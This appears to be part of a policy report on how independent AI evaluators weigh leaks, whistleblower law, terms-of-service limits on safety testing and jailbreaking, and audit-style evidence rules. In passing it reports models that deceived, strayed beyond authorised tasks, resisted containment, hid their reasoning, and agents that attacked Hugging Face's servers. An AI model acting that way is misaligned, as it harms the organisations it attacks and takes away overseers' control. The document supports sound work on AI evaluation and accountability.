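In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it made his answer harder to accept. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Until then, an evaluator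 could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

Press reports based on unnamed insiders usually give an evaluator less to check. In late September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said on the record that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Her statement supports the general reason for the decision, but an evaluator can't tell from it how large the shortfall was.

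On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply settles whether the employees are right. Axios did not give the share of employees who held this view, and some insiders thought the problem could be fixed while others wanted training to stop. An evaluator can still use the report as a reason to ask both companies for the results of their containment tests.

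### Checking that a document is genuine

Asking the company is the quickest way to authenticate a leak, and it worked with Meta. If the company won't comment, an evaluator can look for a second insider who had separate access to the document. Two reporters who have seen the same file count as one source. A leak is also more credible if it contains details that only an insider could have known at the time and that later turn out to be right.

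An evaluator can sometimes authenticate a leaked email using a cryptographic signature called DKIM, which many mail servers attach to every outgoing message. The server computes the signature from the text and some of the headers, using a private key, and the company publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the original file can check that the company's server signed it and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. A screenshot or printout can't be checked this way. The signature also doesn't show that the contents are true, and it is no longer reliable evidence if the private key becomes public.

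Checking a document can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017, The Intercept gave American officials a copy of a leaked intelligence report to authenticate. They noticed creases suggesting that someone had printed the report and carried it out. Their records showed that six people had printed it, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from a work computer and later went to prison. A company can also plant small differences in the copies it gives to different employees, so even an exact quotation may identify the source. Evaluators put a source at less risk if they ask the company about the facts in a document instead of sending it the file.

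A genuine document can still mislead. It may be a draft that nobody adopted, or a policy that the company replaced a month later.

### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), the Journal reported an allegation that confidential information had gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

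In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it referred to a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

Most of what the public knows about the company's investigation comes from a second Journal report, on 22 October, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. In early September, The Information published an article about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. That month, its security team called the three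 researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI suspected the people it fired of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had co-written the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. Some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. According to EconoTimes, the company considered Signal unapproved but told the Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. A headline that attributes the firings to "Signal chats" goes further than OpenAI did. Both summaries come from the same Journal report, so they don't corroborate each other.

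The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they did anything improper. Korbak and Wang also described on social media what OpenAI had told them.

| Subject | The accusation, and where it comes from | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| The article about Astra | OpenAI reportedly began its investigation to find the source | They were not the source, do not know who was, and thought the article undermined their own work |
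| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR; OpenAI has not linked the firings to METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Material shared with other outsiders | The Journal reports OpenAI's suspicion about model designs and Greenblatt | Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, and checked in with his managers |
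| An executive's email | Wang says this was the reason OpenAI gave her | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| A board-level memo | Rumours that the three had shared it | OpenAI never raised it with them, so they could not respond |

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues don't deny that material left the company, but they argue that they kept to "the working norms of the time". They say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along. Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning visible, and he believed senior people at OpenAI supported this. The two sides may therefore agree on much of what the researchers sent but disagree about whether they had permission to send it.

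OpenAI responded on 9 October that the researchers had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The policies and the dates they took effect would be strong evidence of whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says.

Balesni also wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before the dismissals. On 11 September, for example, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But Tech Times UK found nothing in the early reporting that connected such comments with the dismissals. The timing fits both retaliation and an ordinary leak investigation, so the motive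 remains an allegation.

The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, which rules OpenAI thinks they broke, or whether the company ever found The Information's source. The Signal chats might have answered some of this, but messages set to disappear may be gone. Many people use that setting for privacy, so using it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. It may also leave the researchers with less evidence to defend themselves with.

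Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

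OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* discusses his account, in which the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of a security memo he had written. Whoever was right in each case, OpenAI's remaining staff have now twice seen colleagues lose their jobs in disputes over what they shared with outside researchers. Some will probably tell evaluators less, even when the company has authorised the conversation.

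### When someone offers an evaluator a leak

An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be allowed even to read a leaked document, because such agreements often restrict using confidential information as well as publishing it. Many exempt information that the evaluator lawfully receives from someone else, but that exemption probably doesn't apply if the source broke a promise to the company by sharing it. An evaluator that has read the document will also struggle to prove that its later findings didn't draw on it.

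The source is also in more danger, because a company knows which of its staff deal with its evaluators. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. If their report had included a leaked memo, OpenAI would have had a short list of suspects. It could also have refused to work with the investigators again, and they would have lost far more evidence than one memo could supply.

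An evaluator that has no agreement with the company has no access to lose, but it usually has nobody inside who can confirm the document. It may also be liable under American trade-secret law if it acquires a secret while knowing that the source had a duty to protect it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public matter but had played no part in recording it. The court expressly left open whether the same protection would apply to trade secrets.

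It is often best for the evaluator not to take the document. The evaluator can suggest that the source first speak to a lawyer, who can work out which disclosures the law protects. A regulator can demand the original from the company, which removes most doubts about whether it is genuine. A news organisation with experience of leaks can authenticate the document and ask the company to respond. Once the story is published, many confidentiality agreements let the evaluator discuss what has become public, as long as the evaluator didn't cause the leak. METR's staff, for example, could then be free to discuss something they already knew.

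An evaluator can also use a leak solely to decide what to test. Suppose a leaked memo puts the failure rate for a particular kind of request at 4 per cent. The evaluator sends 1,000 such requests to the public model. If the memo is right, about 40 should fail, and the count should rarely fall outside 28 to 52. If 38 fail, the evaluator can publish that result without mentioning the memo, and anyone can repeat the test. If only two fail, the memo was wrong or the company has since fixed the fault. Without the leak, the evaluator might have had to test 500 kinds of request this thoroughly, using 500,000 requests instead of 1,000. When publishing the result, the evaluator should explain that it chose this kind of request because it expected failures, so that nobody mistakes 3.8 per cent for the model's overall failure rate.

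This works less well for an evaluator whose contract restricts the use of confidential information, because choosing a test based on that information counts as using it. It also fails for anything a customer can't test, such as an unreleased model. In those cases the evaluator can ask the company a question, preferably one it asks every developer. If Meta, Google and OpenAI all receive the same request for their rules on conversations with children, none of them can infer from it that one of its own employees has leaked information.

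### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect disclosures to particular recipients, and a private evaluator is not normally one of them.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
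| EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | The company's own channel or a competent authority; the public, under conditions |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Any individual, against liability under trade-secret law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence, and courts under seal |
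| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers |

SB 53 protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. It requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

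These details could matter a lot to the three OpenAI researchers. If OpenAI fired them partly for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect them. But Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. If that was the reason, the act probably wouldn't protect him, however serious the risk he discussed, because METR is a private nonprofit.

In the EU, protection from retaliation for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders could thus report breaches of the Act for more than eight months before that protection began, although the EU's whistleblower directive already covered some related subjects, such as product safety and privacy. The tool accepts anonymous reports and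 lets the AI Office ask the people who send them follow-up questions without knowing who they are.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which could include a leak to the press. The person must normally have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public straight away if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. Handing a file privately to an evaluator doesn't make it public, so this rule doesn't cover it either. But an evaluator under contract to a developer may itself qualify as a whistleblower if it discovers a breach and reports it to an authority.

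The trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports of suspected violations of law to officials at any level of American government. But it protects people only from liability under trade-secret law, so a company can still fire them. The act also covers disclosures made to an official "indirectly", so an employee who gave a document to an evaluator solely to pass on to a regulator could argue that the immunity applied, though few lawyers would advise a client to rely on that argument.

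The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. It would protect reports about dangers to public safety even where the company had broken no law, and employers could not make staff waive that protection. But its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators either, so it would not protect an employee who warned METR.

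When an American employee reports a suspected violation to the federal body that tests AI models, both SB 53 and the trade-secret immunity could apply because that body is a federal authority. A private evaluator who learns that an insider has something to report can therefore help most by explaining, before the insider shares any documents, who can lawfully receive them.

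## Which laws restrain or protect an evaluator who works without permission?

In a hypothetical case, a small American nonprofit wants to check a company's claim that its chatbot won't encourage eating disorders. It opens ordinary accounts, sends 3,000 test requests, collects public posts by users who say the chatbot gave them harmful diet advice, and publishes its findings. The nonprofit has agreed only to the standard terms, so the company can't edit its report, but the company also hasn't promised not to sue.

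### The contract behind every account

The nonprofit accepts a contract when it opens the accounts, and the contract probably forbids part of the test. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can get past a model's safeguards.

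OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but they don't define the boundary between benchmarking and safety testing. Testing whether ChatGPT knows the voting rules looks like benchmarking, but the nonprofit wants to know whether the chatbot will refuse a harmful request, which looks more like safety testing.

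Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The nonprofit could break the policy without jailbreaking, because the policy also bars requests for methods of purging or extreme food restriction. Anthropic lets approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but neither programme fits this project.

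SpaceXSI, the new name of the company behind Grok, is stricter still. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits "adversarial prompting" as well as jailbreaking. Only an official red team (a group the company has approved to attack its system) or people with written consent may circumvent safeguards. Google forbids users to work around Gemini's safety measures, but it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it may make exceptions for some academic and journalistic work.

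| Company | Safety testing | Automated queries | Training other models on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No unsolicited safety testing; benchmarking allowed | Through the API, not on ChatGPT | Not for models meant to replace OpenAI's |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaking needs prior authorisation | With an API key, or where Anthropic permits it | Needs prior authorisation |
| Google | No working around safety measures; some exceptions possible | Through the API | Not for competing models |
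| Meta | Llama's rules bar circumventing its safety measures | Not on Meta's own services without permission | Llama licences since 2024 allow it, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
| SpaceXSI | Only an official red team or people with written consent may circumvent safeguards | Through the API; no unauthorised bots | Not for competing models |

The rules on automation make it slow to test the product that most people use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid users from extracting its answers "automatically or programmatically". The nonprofit can send all 3,000 requests through the API overnight, but it or its volunteers have to type them into the chatbot by hand. Going through a reseller doesn't avoid the restrictions on safety testing. OpenRouter, which METR used to test Chinese models, requires approval for red teaming, according to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*,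 and OpenAI now requires such resellers to get OpenAI's approval.

OpenAI's restriction on competing uses can affect even a nonprofit evaluator that sells no models, because it also covers answers that someone collects in an evaluation and later supplies for training a substitute model. If the nonprofit publishes its transcripts, it can reduce this risk with a licence that excludes such training.

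Some terms could also discourage unflattering findings. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". xAI's June 2025 *Terms of Service* for API customers prohibited the use of tools to benchmark the service, but that clause is missing from the general restrictions in the October 2026 version. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act doesn't permit jailbreaking a model, and it may not cover an organisation that signed up in its own name.

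### Why a ban usually comes before a lawsuit

A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to prove that the breach cost it money. If a charity that studies eating disorders sends 3,000 API requests at a cent each, it pays the company $30, so the company has hardly lost anything. Suing the charity would also draw attention to its findings. The company can instead close the charity's accounts at almost no cost and without going to court.

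SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers let the company end a user's access without notice or refund if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user broke the rules. They also bar removed users from returning. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses give customers at least two business days to fix most breaches before a suspension, but let the company block particular requests or answers without warning if it suspects a violation. An evaluator could easily mistake such a block for a refusal by the model and give the model too good a score. A Google suspension can extend to every service on the account, including email, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Terms of Service*.

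Appeals against account bans seldom succeed, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, so about 3 per cent of appeals succeeded. The figures don't separate researchers from spammers, so they can't show how often Anthropic bans evaluators or how fairly it treats them. A court would be little help to a user banned by OpenAI, because the company's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration and limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater.

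*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues learned of these cases through informal discussions, so they can't say how common suspensions are.

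A ban also leaves a permanent gap in the data of a study that repeats the same questions every week. The nonprofit should save every answer as it arrives and finish the most important tests before it tries anything that might trigger a ban.

### When could a test become a computer crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have. A company can also sue under it, usually only if it lost at least $5,000. For years prosecutors argued that breaking a website's terms was enough to break this law. Three cases have made that much harder to argue:

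- *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned researchers who planned to open fake accounts on job sites to look for discrimination. A federal trial judge in Washington held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the act. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it doesn't prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract.
- *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money, using a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A bad motive doesn't count. The court left open whether a contract can put something off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.
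- *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) concerned a company that copied public profiles with automated software. A federal appeals court held that collecting data that anyone can see without logging in probably isn't access "without authorization". This was a preliminary ruling and doesn't cover pages behind a login. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it.

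So the nonprofit commits no obvious computer crime by asking questions through its own account, even if the questions break the terms of service. Jailbreaking is less certain, since a company could argue that its safeguards are a technical barrier. That argument seems weak when a prompt yields only harmful text, because the text isn't a file the account holder was barred from opening. It is stronger when a prompt exposes the model's hidden instructions or another customer's data.

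Returning to a service after a ban is much riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, which later decided *hiQ*, held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. An evaluator that opens new accounts under other names after such a warning could face a hacking case rather than just a contract dispute.

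In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy's definition of such research covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which probably doesn't include advice that worsens an eating disorder. Harley Geiger, who coordinates an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, told the Stanford HAI workshop in 2024 that the law should also explicitly protect research into bias and harmful outputs. The department's policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

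Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing the access is unauthorised. The act has no public-interest defence. The House of Lords ruled in 1999 that permission to view some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. Such a defence would help someone who finds a way into a company's servers more than someone who tests a chatbot's diet advice.

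Some tests are illegal even if the developer permits them, because a developer can't waive criminal law. Asking a model to produce sexual images of children can be a crime even when the purpose is to check that it refuses. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved testers check whether models can produce such images.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had copy-protected films and software in mind, and an AI model is also software behind technical controls. It isn't clear that jailbreaking a model, which means prompting it to give answers it would otherwise refuse, counts as circumvention. If a court decided it did, the usual minimum award is $200 for each act, so 1,000 jailbreaks could lead to $200,000 in damages.

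The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024, the Librarian refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. That reasoning is mildly reassuring about copyright, but it doesn't establish that jailbreaking is legal. An existing exemption for security research may cover some AI testing. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

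Companies have already described testing of their models as hacking. When OpenAI asked a court in February 2024 to dismiss parts of The New York Times's copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to make it reproduce articles.

### Collecting what users posted

The nonprofit next gathers users' posts from X, whose terms forbid automated collection without permission. Users who break the terms by accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours owe $15,000 per million (CryptoSlate, *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*). At that rate, collecting the roughly 3.4 million posts that the Loss of Control Observatory searched would cost about $50,000 if done in one day. The nonprofit needs only a few hundred posts, too few to trigger that charge, so X would have to prove an actual loss.

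Courts disagree about how far such terms bind. In 2024, one federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not bar the company Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out. Another judge dismissed X's claims against the same company, partly because X was using a contract to control posts that its users held the copyright to.

Privacy law also applies to public posts, especially in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data, which includes a post in which a named user describes an eating disorder. The regulation can also cover an American organisation if it monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. The nonprofit needs a legal ground for using the posts, and it should keep only the data it needs. The GDPR makes allowances for research, for journalism and for information that people have clearly made public themselves,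 but the details vary by country. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A volunteer who donates chats can agree to share their own messages but not the medical history of a sister they mentioned. Removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote a public post, since anyone can find the author by searching for its exact words. The nonprofit would do better to paraphrase the posts and store the originals securely.

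### Publishing the results

A company that dislikes an evaluator's report may sue for defamation, but in the United States it has to prove that a factual statement was false. A well-known company usually also has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. English law is harder on publishers, who normally have to prove that what they wrote was true. But a business has to show serious financial loss before it can sue, and publishers have a defence for responsible reporting in the public interest.

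Companies may try to avoid these hurdles by suing over how a researcher got the data. In 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on X, for breach of contract and unauthorised access to data. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Advertisers had left because of the report's content, so X could not recover the lost revenue by suing over how the nonprofit had collected its data. X appealed.

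X has done better against Media Matters, a group that had published screenshots of major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued in Texas in November 2023, arguing that Media Matters had produced the pairings by following only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page repeatedly. X didn't deny that the advertisements had appeared beside the posts. In August 2024 a federal judge in Fort Worth refused to dismiss the case. By mid-2025 Media Matters had not lost at trial, but it had reportedly spent about $15 million on legal fees in its disputes with X and others.

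The difference between the two cases partly reflects where X sued. California has a law that lets judges quickly dismiss suits aimed at public debate. Texas has one too, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas doesn't apply it. SpaceXSI, which belongs to the same corporate group as X, requires its consumers to bring and answer lawsuits in two Texas counties, one of which includes Fort Worth.

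The Media Matters case also suggests how an evaluator should write a report. If the nonprofit got harmful diet advice in 12 of 3,000 attempts, it should state both numbers and explain how it chose the requests. A company would then struggle to argue that the nonprofit had presented a rare failure as a common one.

Trade-secret law poses much less risk to an evaluator who has only tested the product than to one who has received a leaked file. American law does not treat independent discovery or reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and EU law is similar unless a valid contract restricts the tester. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that copying millions of freely available insurance quotes with a bot could be improper, because together the quotes revealed much of a secret database. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors,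 brought trade-secret, hacking and copyright claims against a competitor, alleging that it had used prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a request) to extract the chatbot's system prompt. A court might treat a nonprofit more leniently than a competitor, but an evaluator that finds a system prompt should get legal advice before publishing it in full.

### Promises not to punish researchers

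Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers make two promises, called safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical one, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any suspended by mistake.

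In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, both Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over this.

After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was progress, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. It is even less clear now that OpenAI's usage policies forbid unsolicited safety testing. Many other corporate safe harbours cover only security. For example, IBM's *Safe Harbor Policy* (2025) protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability".

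HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find software flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers in the announcement but doesn't name any company that has adopted the framework. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the diet chatbot were a health company's app built on OpenAI's model, the health company could authorise tests of its app, but OpenAI could still close the account.

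Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies attach a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, based on the software licences that universities already sign. It would permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive subjects. The addendum would suit academics better than the imagined nonprofit, which may not have an ethics board.

### What European rules offer

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data to study risks to society, such as harm to users' health. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This route opened in October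 2025. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, need to meet fewer conditions to get data that is already public on the platform.

The second right could help the nonprofit collect posts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. But Davidson and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the access rules cover language models. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but a service has these duties only once the Commission designates it. Even then, the right to data about a service would not include a right to jailbreak it.

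The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a safe harbour for testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They need not do this for a model that is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for tests or published findings, which covers account bans as well as lawsuits.

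Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

This is the strongest protection that major developers have accepted, but signatories publish criteria and choose who gets it from the evaluators who apply. The imagined nonprofit never applied, so it can't count on the promise. If it applied and were selected, it would gain protection but would be using access granted by the developer.

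### Would a safe harbour also shelter misuse?

Developers have good reasons to resist a broad promise. A request for instructions to make a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a criminal or a researcher, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Developers also worry that competitors will train cheap copies of a model on its answers. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The MIT team that studied the 2024 election gathered a similar number of answers, though from a dozen models, so a developer can't recognise copying by volume alone.

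Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used the instructions, sold them or never reported the flaw would break the rules and lose the protection. A company could exclude the training of competing models from the safe harbour without hindering most evaluators, who don't need to train one. These replies seem convincing for lawsuits, since a company gives up very little by promising not to sue people who followed its rules.

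The technical safe harbour is harder to defend. A company has to decide within minutes whether to stop a suspicious account, long before anyone can judge the user's motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, give them special API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. Known criminals would not get a key, and a competitor would find it harder to pose as thousands of customers.

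But special keys would also let the developer identify which requests are tests, so it could give evaluators a better model than everyone else. Longpre and colleagues' other option, an independent appeal after a suspension, avoids this problem because researchers can use ordinary accounts. The nonprofit could file a dated plan of its test with a university before it starts, and show the plan only if the developer closes its accounts. It would still lose access during the appeal.

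## How should evidence of such unequal quality be combined?

Financial auditors also check a company's claims about itself using evidence that comes largely from the company, and they have written rules for ranking that evidence. In the United States, the main rules are in *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 500 or a version of it, such as *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. A revision is under way, and IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

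Under both standards, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally ranks above the company's own. A company that wants to mislead its auditor can alter its own records, but would need the outside source's help to alter that source's records. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves ranks above evidence that someone relays to them, and an original document ranks above a copy. Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. They also can't conclude that a safeguard works just because the company's staff say so. By that rule, OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had patched its monitoring doesn't establish that the monitoring now works.

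FRC warns that even an independent source may be unreliable if it doesn't know the subject. Hugging Face, for instance, misjudged why OpenAI's agents had attacked it, because it couldn't see their reasoning. The most reliable evidence may also have little to do with the question. A satellite image is hard to fake but reveals almost nothing about how a model behaves. CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported* quotes guidance from the American board's staff that the more relevant information "may not be the most reliable". For example, a leaked memo may answer the exact question but be a forgery.

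Auditors also choose where to start based on the error they are looking for. To find debts missing from a company's books, they start with unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements and look for each one in the books. An evaluator who wants to know whether a developer's list of incidents is complete should likewise start from outside records, such as the edits that agents made to the German wiki, and check whether each event is on the list. Starting from the list would show only whether the listed incidents happened.

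### Asking outsiders directly

Auditors often write to a company's bank or customers to confirm a balance. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to check, then sends each request and receives each answer directly, so the company has little chance to intercept or change anything. This is difficult in practice. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) records that the board's inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations, and that some auditors faced enforcement action for failing to keep control of the process.

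An evaluator could use the same method with a developer's cloud host, its customers or a company whose servers an agent attacked. If the developer forwards a customer's logs, the evaluator should ask the customer for them as well. PCAOB (2025) explains a similar rule for electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to its auditor. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor must test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over it.

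A form that leaves the answer blank may produce more reliable evidence than one that states a figure and asks whether it is right, though fewer people reply to the blank form because it takes more effort to complete. An evaluator should therefore ask an attacked company when the agent first reached its servers, rather than whether it was on 9 July.

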